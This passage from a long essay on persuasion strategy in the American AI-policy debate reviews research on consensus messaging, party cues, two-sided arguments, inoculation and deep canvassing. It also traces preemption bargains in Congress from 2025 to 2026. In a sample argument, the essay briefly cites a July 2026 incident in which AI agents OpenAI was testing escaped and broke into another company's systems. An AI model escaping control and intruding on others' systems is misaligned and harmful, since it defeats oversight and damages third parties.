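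Both readings can be true of the same person. An executive's actions when heeding a warning would hurt the company are better evidence than the warning itself. In 2023 Altman told senators that powerful AI models should need a licence. The next year OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have required safety tests. However, Altman also said that the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A pause sets a company back, but the company might do it simply to avoid another embarrassing breach.

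When the head of an AI company calls for everyone to slow down together, it is hard to tell whether the call is sincere. An executive who fears AI might make it because slowing down alone would let a rival take the lead, but so might a cynical one who expects the others to refuse. The sincere executive would be more likely to sign a binding agreement.

Audiences may also interpret a message according to their politics, which may be why liberals found company heads more convincing than conservatives did in Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026).

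Employees who resign usually have a stronger claim to sincerity. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, even though he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after a public outcry, and he kept the shares. Jacob Coxon, whose name is on the July letter, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested.

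A resignation is still weak evidence of how many colleagues agree. Among thousands of employees, some will be very frightened, and they are the most likely to leave and give interviews. Some who leave also have a new employer to promote. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, saying that safety had taken a back seat to products, and joined Anthropic within weeks. The July signatories who kept their jobs took a smaller risk than those who resigned, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The 267 who stayed anonymous took even less risk, though their choice suggests that some feared consequences.

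### Messages about scientific consensus

Climate campaigners often cite the consensus among scientists instead of individual experts. Their standard message is that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. The message is meant to show people that they had underestimated the agreement, which should make them surer of the science, then more worried, and finally supportive of action.

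In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), Većkalov and colleagues randomly assigned 10,527 people to one of three messages. One said that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, another added that 88% of surveyed climate experts consider climate change a crisis, and the third was a control. Before reading their message, participants estimated the 97% agreement at about 85% on average.

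| Outcome of the standard message | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.47 |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 |
| Worry | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.02, consistent with no effect |

People learned what scientists think but barely changed their own views. The first effect, 0.47, puts the average person who read the message ahead of about 68% of the control group, while the second, 0.10, puts them ahead of 54%. A single message also did not noticeably increase support for action. It corrected people on the right and people who distrust climate scientists somewhat more than others, mainly because their initial estimates were lower. The researchers recruited through social media and 68% of participants had degrees, so the exact figures might differ in the wider public.

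The longer version worked no better than the standard one. Participants had already guessed the 88% figure to within about four points, which left little to correct. The researchers also suggest that 88% may be too low to convince people, since earlier studies found that even a little visible dissent weakens such messages.

This makes the method harder to copy for AI, where dissent is substantial and public. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an agent people might fail to control. Yann LeCun, a famous AI researcher and Meta's former chief AI scientist, calls fears of an unstoppable takeover overblown. TVW quotes him as saying that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI". If an advocate claims that scientists agree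 about extinction, an opponent can quote LeCun in response.

Citing a typical estimate also has problems. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW that the median researcher in an AI Impacts survey put the chance that AI "kills us all" at something like 10%. The survey used three versions of the question, with medians of 5%, 5% and 10%, and all three also covered humans permanently losing power without going extinct. A median also doesn't show that researchers agree, because half of the answers lie below it. Of the arguments AI Impacts tested on the public, the one from expert opinion did worst.

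Experts agree more about weaker claims. In Field's survey, 78% of experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A campaign could truthfully cite that figure, though the sample was small and only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the theory that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things such as self-preservation. The campaign should first find out how many experts the public thinks agree. If people already guess about 78%, the climate results suggest that the message will have almost no effect.

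### Party leaders and the risk of a partisan split

For many voters, the most familiar authority on a new policy is their own party. Political scientists use the term *party cue* for a signal of where a party or its leader stands. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* reviews earlier work on the power of such cues, including a 2019 study in which people who learned how each party had voted in Congress moved towards their own party's position. If Republican leaders opposed AI rules and Democratic leaders supported them, voters could follow their leaders, and the cross-party majority for regulation might break up.

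People disagree about how much argument could achieve after that. In 2013 James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus published experiments on offshore oil drilling and on legal status for young immigrants. They varied the strength of the arguments that people read and whether the two parties appeared close or far apart. People tended to side with the stronger argument when the parties seemed close, but when the parties seemed far apart, they followed their own party even if its argument was weaker, and felt more confident in the opinion they formed.

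Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand found in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023) that messages were about as persuasive when people knew their party's leader disagreed, which is encouraging for campaigners. They tested 48 messages on 24 issues, sometimes telling participants that Donald Trump or Joe Biden, whichever led their party, took the opposite view. The leaders' positions also moved opinion, often by more than the messages did. In MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, the researchers explain that people treated the leader's position and the argument as separate pieces of evidence. Brailey and Kelly reanalysed the experiment in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and confirmed the main results.

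Suppose an argument for testing AI models raises Republican support by 4 points, and news that Trump opposes testing lowers it by 6. If the two effects add up, as Tappin and his co-authors found, Republicans who hear both end up 2 points lower than if they had heard neither. The argument still raises support by 4 points among Republicans who know Trump's position. In the polarised debate that Druckman and his co-authors described, it would raise support by much less.

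The newer study is the better guide for now because it covers far more issues. But it presented the leaders' positions without the justifications that partisan media normally supply. The older experiments came closer to a full partisan fight by telling people how far apart the parties were. The debate over AI policy hasn't become that partisan, although it could.

*How new issues become polarized*, which draws on a survey of legislators and case studies, found broad support in both parties during the early years of AI policy, partly because neither party had yet given its members a position to follow. That may be changing. Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, argues that Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws clarified where each side stands. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that Republicans and Democrats had viewed AI companies similarly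 in 2024, but that Republicans had since come to view them more favorably and Democrats less so.

Support for particular rules has split much less. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to cooperate voluntarily. Weeks later, 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats told the AI Policy Institute they would support a formal government review of the most advanced models before release, according to the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* Either Republicans had heard the president's view and disagreed, or many hadn't heard it. The second possibility is more worrying for safety advocates, because those Republicans could still change their minds if the president's view were publicized more widely.

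Surveys from 2025 can't show whether party leaders influence their supporters' views on AI. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that American Democrats and German Greens favored moderating AI output more than other parties' supporters did, which matches their leaders' positions. But people may choose a party because they already hold such views. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that support depended largely on whether people thought existing rules went far enough, though politics mattered more among those who saw AI as a risk. Testing whether leaders have an influence would require an experiment that randomly varies what people hear about their leaders' positions on AI.

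Support from one party can also reduce support among the other party's voters. Ma and Miles (2025) told Americans where the parties stood on an invented trade agreement, and support fell when people's own party opposed it or the other party backed it. If opinion on AI policy works the same way, a Democratic senator who champions a safety bill could reduce Republican support for it before any Republican leader takes a position. Campaigners can reduce that risk by presenting a supporter from each party at the same time, as the Future of Life Institute did with Bannon and Rice.

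## Conceding points in an argument

A speaker without a famous name or an unexpected ally can still earn trust by admitting that opponents are partly right. A safety advocate might grant that AI has never caused a catastrophe, and a light-touch advocate might grant that chatbots have hurt some teenagers. Giving up a point like this is a *concession*. (Camps also make concessions in negotiations, where they drop a demand to get something in return.)

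A concession can make a speaker more credible, because people who only want to win an argument seldom volunteer facts that hurt their case. It can also lower a listener's resistance. Someone with an objection in mind may spend a whole speech rehearsing it, and may listen better once the speaker has raised it. But listeners who had never thought of the objection may find it convincing, and opponents can quote the admission and leave out what followed.

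Whether conceding a point helps or hurts an argument depends on what the audience already knows. A congressional aide who has sat through several hearings on AI will have heard the usual objections, while a voter who gives AI little thought may not have.

### Mentioning an objection and answering it

A *two-sided message* mentions opposing arguments, and it is *refutational* if it also answers them. During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and his colleagues tested one-sided and two-sided messages about the war against Japan on American soldiers. The one-sided message worked better on soldiers who already agreed with it, and the two-sided message worked better on those who didn't. This suggested that speakers should present only their own side to people who already agree with them and both sides to people who don't.

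A 1991 meta-analysis of the existing experiments, by the communication researcher Mike Allen, supports a different rule. Two-sided messages were more persuasive than one-sided messages when they answered the objection, but less persuasive when they only mentioned it. The data fitted the explanation that listeners discount a speaker who seems to be hiding something. Allen also tested whether the better choice depended on the audience's initial opinion, as Hovland's result implied, but the data did not fit that idea.

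Daniel O'Keefe reached the same conclusion in a larger meta-analysis in 1999. His *Persuasive Success and Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) summarises the results as correlations between message type and persuasion. Across 42 studies, answering the objection was more persuasive than ignoring it, with an average correlation of 0.08. Across 65 studies, mentioning the objection without answering it was less persuasive than ignoring it, with an average correlation of −0.05. Both effects are small. The average person who read a message that answered the objection would be more persuaded than about 56% of those who read one that ignored it. For a message that mentioned the objection without answering it, the figure is about 46%.

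O'Keefe also found that messages work slightly better when they state their conclusion outright and make a specific recommendation, so an advocate who concedes a point should still say exactly what they want.

In a newer analysis of the same 107 comparisons, *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) found an average difference of almost exactly zero between one-sided and two-sided messages. This average pools two-sided messages that answered objections with those that didn't, so the advantage of the first kind cancels the disadvantage of the second. When they analyzed the two kinds separately, they still found a statistically significant disadvantage for messages that left objections unanswered.

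Their more important finding is how much the results vary. For two-sided messages, they estimated that a new comparison would probably find a correlation between −0.28 and 0.27. Part of that spread comes from mixing the two kinds of message, but they found similar variation in nearly all of the 30 message choices they examined, even under specific conditions. Answering an objection is a sensible default, but it will sometimes be the wrong choice.

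Recent experiments on people with firm beliefs are less encouraging. *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages on the Non-Effectiveness* (2026) tested 1,124 people who believed in homeopathy. Participants read that the scientific evidence as a whole shows homeopathy works no better than a placebo, and some also read about isolated studies that appeared to support it. Acknowledging those studies did not change more people's beliefs than presenting the overall evidence alone.

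In the first two of the three experiments, people more often gave up their belief when they read the favourable studies first, then said how far they trusted research on homeopathy, and only then read about the consensus. Having just said they trusted the research, they may have found it awkward to reject its overall conclusion. In the third experiment, the order of the information did not matter if nobody asked about trust in between. An advocate could similarly ask a sceptic whether they trust a testing institute before revealing what it found, but the sceptic might feel trapped.

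In experiments Xu and Petty published between 2022 and 2024, messages that acknowledged the reader's position made people with strong views say they were more open to the other side, without changing their opinions. That could still help an advocate who expects to meet the same legislator again.

### One argument in three versions

Suppose a safety advocate wants independent tests of powerful AI models before release. An obvious objection is that no AI catastrophe has happened. The advocate could ignore it, mention it or answer it:

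- **One-sided:** "Companies are building AI systems that they may not be able to control. Congress should require independent tests before they release them."
- **Objection mentioned:** "AI has never caused a catastrophe. But companies are building systems that they may not be able to control, and Congress should require independent tests before they release them."
- **Objection answered:** "AI has never caused a catastrophe. But the record of today's systems tells us little about much more capable ones, and there are already warning signs. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and broke into another company's systems. Congress should require independent tests before companies release models that could do worse."

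An advocate who uses the second version may feel they have answered the objection, because they say "but" and go on to the danger, though a doubtful listener has heard a good reason to relax and no reason to discount it. In the third version, the advocate accepts the fact and disputes the conclusion people draw from it. The advocate needs to cite the real incident, because one could say of any imaginary disaster that a clean record proves nothing. The advocate also doesn't say that the agents wanted to hurt anyone, a claim the evidence would not support.

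Nobody appears to have tested these three versions. In a fair experiment, all three would mention the break-in, since otherwise the third might be more persuasive only because it contains more evidence. If the true advantage matched O'Keefe's average, researchers comparing two versions would need about 1,200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The objection that AI hasn't caused a catastrophe is fairly safe to raise because almost everyone already knows this. The same goes for the admission in the Engagious script that the danger sounds like science fiction. Listing unfamiliar objections without replies is riskier, and may explain why estimates of the danger fell in the first round of the AI Impacts survey.

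A light-touch advocate faces the same choice. "AI has done some harm, but its benefits are far greater" leaves listeners thinking about companies that hurt people and want no rules. A better version might be: "Some chatbots have harmed teenagers, and Congress should pass a law to protect them. Making every developer of a powerful model apply for a licence is a poor way to do that, and it would shut out small companies." This is risky because the advocate has now accepted one law, and legislators may ask why the same reasoning doesn't apply to other harms. A law on chatbots and children could also expand later, as supporters of everyday messages hope.

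### Answering an argument before people hear it

*Inoculation* protects an opinion against a later attack. The speaker warns people that someone will try to change their minds, gives them a weak form of the counter-argument and refutes it. The psychologist William McGuire developed the technique in the early 1960s and named it after vaccination. He tested it on beliefs that people had rarely heard questioned, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. People who had read attacks on these beliefs along with refutations resisted a later, stronger attack better than people who had read only supporting arguments.

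In later experiments, inoculation protected people about equally well against arguments they had been warned about and arguments they had not. Protection began to weaken after about two weeks. People who felt that their opinion was under greater threat were not significantly more resistant, so the experiments did not support the theory's claim that warnings work by creating this feeling.

A safety advocate could use inoculation just before a vote by telling a legislator, "You will hear that this bill helps China, but it applies to every model sold here, including Chinese ones." An advocate of light regulation could warn the same legislator that supporters will call the bill modest, and then point to its broadest clause. A legislator who meets with both has to compare their rebuttals.

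Most recent research on inoculation is about misinformation. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Games and videos that taught people about manipulation helped them tell reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious of news in general. According to the American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, such effects last at least a week, and three months or more with brief reminders.

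These results don't carry over easily to arguments about AI policy. A news story can be shown to be false, whereas informed people disagree about whether safety rules would help China. An advocate who treats the claim that they would as a trick may insult listeners who find it reasonable. If the advocate refutes only a weak version of the argument, a listener who later hears the strong version may conclude that the advocate didn't understand it or hid it.

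### Deep canvassing

In a private conversation, a speaker can go further and not contradict the other person at all. In *deep canvassing*, a canvasser talks to a voter, usually on their doorstep, asking what they think and listening without judging, even if the answer is offensive. The two then exchange personal stories connected with the issue, and the canvasser encourages the voter to see what their own experience has in common with someone else's. The canvasser gives up the chance to correct the voter, but doesn't pretend to agree.

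In 2014, *Science* published an early study of the method, which reported lasting changes in opinion on gay marriage after short conversations. The journal retracted it months later. Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016) credits two political scientists, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, with exposing the study's problems when they tried to repeat the findings.

Broockman and Kalla then ran their own experiment, reported in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), in which 56 canvassers spoke to 501 voters in South Florida. They randomly assigned each voter to either a roughly ten-minute conversation about transgender people or a placebo conversation about recycling. The conversations about transgender people reduced prejudice, and the effect lasted at least three months. It was larger than the change in Americans' attitudes towards gay and lesbian people between 1998 and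 2012, according to Science Codex's *Brief face-to-face talk can shift anti-transgender attitudes*. Chipman (2016) reports that the conversations also raised support for laws against discrimination, and that this support survived when the researchers showed voters opposing arguments.

In a 2020 paper, Kalla and Broockman tested which part of the conversation was responsible. In three experiments, 230 canvassers spoke to 6,869 voters in seven places about transgender people or unauthorised immigrants. In the first, some canvassers used arguments alone and had no effect. Others had the same conversation but also exchanged stories without judging, and the voters' attitudes were still more favourable at least four months later, whereas the effects of most election campaigning don't last. The effect was only 0.08 standard deviations, enough to make the average voter's attitudes more favourable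 than those of about 53% of the comparison group.

These experiments were about prejudice against groups of people, which usually isn't why voters oppose AI regulation. Stories may therefore matter less and arguments more. The method also suits some AI topics better than others. A translator who has lost work, a parent whose child became attached to a chatbot, and a patient waiting for a treatment that AI might help find all have personal stories to exchange. Nobody has such a story about human extinction, and although advocates could talk about a time when they trusted a machine or a company too much, that is very different from the danger they fear.

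Cost also limits canvassing, because an organisation has to train canvassers and send them to many doors to get a few hundred conversations. Canvassing makes more sense for winning a local vote on a data centre or persuading a few undecided legislators than for changing national opinion.

### Conversations with a language model

A conversation might persuade better than a leaflet for two reasons besides sympathy. The speaker can fit the argument to the listener, and the listener may think harder when they have to reply. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 to test both explanations. The model could adjust its approach for each participant while making much the same points to all of them, which is hard for human canvassers.

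They ran two online experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one with 1,819 on how schools handle controversial topics. GPT-4 argued against each participant's original position in one of four ways:

- a single general message;
- a single message tailored to the participant's background and beliefs;
- a conversation of six turns in which the model argued directly;
- a conversation of six turns in the style of *motivational interviewing*, a counselling method in which the model gave no arguments and asked about the participant's own experience and reasons.

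Argyle and colleagues expected the general message to have the smallest effect and motivational interviewing the largest, but the first three approaches did about equally well. Significant effects averaged about 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with control groups. Motivational interviewing was often the weakest, and it had no clear effect on views about immigration. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of around two points between approaches, so a large advantage for tailoring or conversation is unlikely, at least in exchanges this short.

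This finding casts some doubt on deep canvassing, which also relies on listening and on people's own experience. Kalla and Broockman found that arguments failed without stories, but in this experiment arguments worked and gentle questions mostly didn't. However, the language model had no life story to offer in return, and participants had no reason to care what it thought of them. Argyle and colleagues suggest that the benefit of conversation may come from such social features rather than from the extra thinking. They also recorded opinions straight after an exchange that lasted a few minutes at most, whereas the canvassing studies looked for effects months later.

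A campaign with little money can reasonably start with a good general argument. Writing a separate version for every type of voter may not be worth the trouble.

Agreeing with an argument also didn't generally make participants more willing to respect people who had held that view all along or to see them as reasonable. The exception was after the conversations about schools, where tolerance was often one of the model's arguments. A safety advocate might therefore convince a light-touch advocate on one point and still find them unwilling to work together.

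### Admitting uncertainty

Admitting uncertainty is also a concession, and campaigners often fear that audiences will trust them less for it. For facts and figures, the loss of trust seems to be small. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and her colleagues published five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. People who read that a figure was uncertain noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and its source only slightly less. Most of this loss came from vague verbal statements of uncertainty rather than from numerical ranges.

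That supports giving a range, but the experiments mostly concerned measured quantities, such as unemployment. An estimate that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction is a judgement, and a listener who mistakes it for a measurement may feel cheated on learning where it came from. The speaker can avoid this by saying whose judgement it is and how widely others differ.

In a 2020 review of earlier research, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that reporting disagreement among experts tended to reduce trust or belief, whereas giving error margins and probabilities generally did no harm. This is a problem for safety advocates because AI experts disagree in public. Admitting the disagreement first and explaining why it doesn't settle the policy is probably safer than letting an opponent reveal it. Safety advocates could use the disagreement to argue for testing by saying, "Experts disagree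 about how dangerous these systems will become, and independent tests would help us find out." Advocates of light-touch regulation can use the same uncertainty to argue that strict rules are premature.

Sounding certain about a claim reduces trust if the claim turns out to be wrong. In experiments that Elizabeth Tenney and her colleagues published in 2007, mock jurors found a confident witness more believable than a hesitant one. But once both had made a mistake, jurors preferred the witness who had admitted being unsure about that point. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner found that playing down the uncertainty in a forecast could raise support at first, but later reversals could cancel this gain or reduce trust in science.

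Both sides of the AI debate have made claims that could later be used against them. A safety advocate who says AI will take most office jobs by a certain year will face the same audience when that year arrives. An official who says the idea of imminent AGI has already been disproved will also face the same audience later. Opponents still cite OpenAI's 2019 warning about its text generator as a reason to ignore newer warnings.

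Soares and Yudkowsky have a harder choice, because they are close to certain that superhuman AI built with current methods would kill everyone. Giving a lower number to sound reasonable would mislead people about what they believe. They can still say that most experts give much lower estimates and explain why they disagree. Their central prediction can't be proved wrong before someone builds such a system, so until then listeners can judge them only on nearer forecasts, such as how soon AI will be able to do a particular job. They can lose trust most easily by sounding too sure about those forecasts.

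## Trading concessions between camps: bargains over AI law

People may concede a weak point in an argument just to win trust, but they usually want something in return for giving up a demand in a negotiation. The biggest bargain on offer in American AI policy would give light-touch advocates preemption of state laws and give safety advocates federal rules for *frontier* models, the most capable ones. Each camp wants its own law more than it dislikes the other's, so a trade could suit both.

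### How a trade can help both sides

*Logrolling* is a trade in which each side supports what the other wants most. Suppose each camp scores the possible laws, counting no new federal law as zero:

| | Preemption | Federal safety law | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-touch advocates | +10 | −3 | +7 |
| Safety advocates | −6 | +8 | +2 |

Neither camp would accept the other's law alone, but both gain from passing the two together. The scores are invented, and real ones are hard to find. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster use of AI would raise tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this figure rests on the group's own assumptions.

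The trade can fail if Congress passes one law before the other. Suppose preemption passes now and the safety law follows with probability p. Safety advocates' expected payoff is 8p − 6, which is positive only if p is greater than 0.75. They have good reason to doubt that p is that high, because light-touch advocates would already have their +10 and could keep all of it by blocking the safety law. If the safety law passed first, light-touch advocates could expect to gain if the probability of preemption following was above 0.3, so they need less trust to concede first.

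Safety advocates need a *credible commitment*, a promise they can rely on because breaking it would be difficult or damaging for the other side. Putting preemption and the safety rules in one bill mostly provides this, but preemption can take effect the day the president signs, while a safety rule may have to wait for an agency to decide how to measure danger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found this imbalance in an AI developer's proposal for federal rules, which described preemption in far more detail than the methods of measurement.

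An expiry date also helps. If preemption lapsed after three years and safety advocates therefore lost only 3 points from it, they would gain overall whenever p exceeded 0.375.

A deal that scores above zero may still be worse than waiting. Safety advocates who think they have an even chance of winning the safety law without giving up anything should value waiting at +4 and refuse a deal worth +2. If they instead fear an even chance that preemption will pass alone, waiting is worth −3 and they should accept. The scores also leave out groups that aren't part of the negotiation. A child-safety group, for example, could lose the state laws it fought for and get little from rules on frontier models.

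### A ban with nothing in return

The ten-year ban on state AI regulation that Republicans put into their 2025 budget bill wasn't a trade, because it would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws without supplying a federal replacement (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The laws at risk covered much more than frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a group that favours AI safeguards, listed examples on children's online safety, consumer protection and governments' own use of AI.

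Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tried to save the ban on state AI laws by making concessions to a fellow Republican, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. According to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*, the ban would have lasted five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's images and likenesses. The second exemption mattered to Tennessee's country musicians.

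Blackburn backed out on the last night. She said there were problems with the language, according to *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*, an Associated Press report carried by WCCB Charlotte. Critics had noticed that even an exempted law might still be blocked if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, which could have made the exemptions worth very little. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* also quotes her as saying that Congress couldn't block the states until it had passed federal protections such as the Kids Online Safety Act.

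The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Opposition to the ban was weaker than that margin suggests, since Cruz himself voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed.

### Ball's proposal and Leicht's case for a truce

In October 2025 Dean Ball, who had recently left the Trump administration, offered disclosure rules in return. His draft law, set out in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, would require companies that spend heavily on AI research to publish how they test for and reduce severe dangers. Developers of widely used language models would have to publish how they intend the models to behave, along with any changes they make for children.

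In exchange, states could not pass new laws on AI developers for three years in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health. They could still tell therapists or schools how to use AI. General laws, such as those on fraud and civil rights, would still apply, and people harmed by AI could still sue. Unlike the ban on state laws, the transparency duties would be permanent.

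Ball's design deals with the commitment problem, since safety advocates would receive their half of the bargain at once and keep it. But they would have gained little in return for their concession, because California had just passed SB 53, a law requiring similar disclosures, and Ball himself wrote that most frontier developers already produce such documents.

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, supported the trade but thought it offered safety advocates too little. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, he argues that they would need at least light federal testing before release, or minimal rules on the companies themselves. In return, they would have to accept preemption that reached beyond frontier safety and stop adding other groups' demands to the bill.

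He urges both camps to settle soon, while they still dominate the debate, because he expects more voters to notice AI. Those voters will worry about jobs and children, he predicts, and legislators will respond with bills that do little to control frontier models. If safety advocates get a clause into one of these bills, its sponsors will cut that clause first when they need another vote, because few voters would miss it. An industry super PAC could also frighten legislators away from safety groups. He expects light-touch advocates to lose influence too, because they bring the Republican party expertise and money but few voters.

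Leicht wanted the talks to start in private, because a safety group that negotiates openly may anger its allies even if no deal results, and an eager public offer looks desperate. In a follow-up essay, Leicht added terms for a truce. Safety advocates would stop trying to drive technology-industry figures out of the administration, since their likely replacements understood AI less well, and the industry figures would stop attacking safety groups.

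### Why each side refused

Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI newsletter Transformer, rejected the bargain in its article *A deal not worth making*. Supporters of the ban had failed to find even 50 votes in the Senate, and a future attempt would probably need 60. Hashim argued that Democrats would demand more exceptions, and that each one would lose Republican votes. He also argued that if safety advocates abandoned the industry's other critics, they would confirm the suspicion that they were secretly close to the industry and would have no help in the next fight. He proposed a narrower exchange, in which Congress would regulate frontier safety and override state laws on that subject only.

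Hashim and Leicht both expected other worries about AI to overshadow frontier safety. Leicht concluded that safety advocates should make a deal while they still had something to offer, but Hashim thought they would need their allies more than ever.

Some supporters of light-touch regulation saw no reason to make concessions, an attitude Leicht describes as "why compromise, when we hold all the cards". David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic that month of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The accusation did little to reassure people who were considering a deal.

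In *A Coalition For The Future*, Leicht recalls private talks about a "grand bargain" at The Curve, a Berkeley conference that both camps attend. Few of the people he met there would have turned the deal down if they could have made it law themselves. But people on each side doubted that the other meant it, and some wondered whether they could trick the other side into giving more.

### Preemption without a bargain

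President Trump tried to preempt state AI laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and cut off some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) quotes Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, as saying that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. Formally, he is right, since an order can't repeal a statute, but a state may still give way to avoid a lawsuit or keep a grant.

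Colorado weakened its AI law in May 2026 while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it, before any court had ruled. It isn't clear how much the lawsuits contributed to the change. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent and died in the state Senate after a hostile letter from the White House. Fiefia then beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote.

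In March 2026 the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development or penalising developers when other people use their models to break the law. States would keep their general laws on fraud and child protection, their power over where data centres go, and control over their own use of AI. The framework proposed federal rules on children's safety, but it opposed creating any new body to regulate AI and included no requirement to disclose catastrophic risks. Agencies would only have to understand the national security implications of frontier models and plan for them.

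*The Federal AI Policy Framework*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, complains that the White House framework would eliminate state laws on frontier safety "without substituting anything in return". Its author might have accepted the framework if it had spared those laws. So the White House had met some of Blackburn's demands from the previous summer but still offered safety advocates almost nothing.

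Blackburn, who had blocked the ban in 2025, was by then negotiating too. She released her own draft two days before the framework, and the law firm Alston & Bird found that the two differed most on copyright, developers' liability and the legal protection of websites. In June, according to AESOP Academy (2026), which summarises reports by Axios and The Hill, she was leading talks on a package that would exchange preemption for the Kids Online Safety Act and a bill protecting performers from AI imitations.

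### The bills of 2026

In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026) argued from the light-touch side that even a president with a sympathetic Congress needed the other party. The first serious attempt at a trade over frontier safety came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on 4 June that their draft, the Great American AI Act, would preempt state laws for three years. In return, developers would have to disclose safety information, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft also provided for independent organisations to verify developers' claims.

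The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, calling preemption a "non-starter". In a letter, 203 state lawmakers warned that companies would use the three-year freeze in court to attack state laws. LawAI, a legal research group, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far but said Congress should not pass it without narrowing the preemption.

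The sponsors narrowed their proposal and, on 23 July, introduced the FRONTIER Act with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. It covers only developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and overrides state rules for them on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, also describes a federal power to restrict a model when a catastrophe seems imminent, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. The developer can demand a quick hearing at which the government must justify the order, and no federal official may restrict a model on those grounds by any other route. This is another small trade, in which the government gains an emergency power and companies gain protection from ad hoc restrictions.

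This is close to the narrow deal that Hashim wanted nine months earlier. But in November Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and the terms changed again. On 19 November Trahan proposed *floor preemption*, which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

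| Proposal | What states would lose | What others would get |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, mid-2025 | Most AI laws for ten years | No federal replacement |
| Cruz and Blackburn, June 2025 | Most AI laws for five years | Exceptions for children and likenesses |
| Ball, October 2025 | New laws in four areas for three years | Permanent transparency duties |
| White House, March 2026 | Rules on AI development | Federal child-safety rules |
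| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Many rules on developers for three years | Disclosure, incident reports, whistleblower protection, verification |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New frontier-safety duties in three areas | Similar duties in federal law, and emergency powers |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only weaker rules | More incident reporting, audits of AI that builds AI |

Over about 17 months, the proposed preemption became narrower and the concessions offered in exchange grew. Safety advocates who refused the first offers have so far been right to expect better ones. They also had some luck, including the Hugging Face break-in, and waiting had drawbacks. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of these bills, so the federal safety rules were still only proposals.

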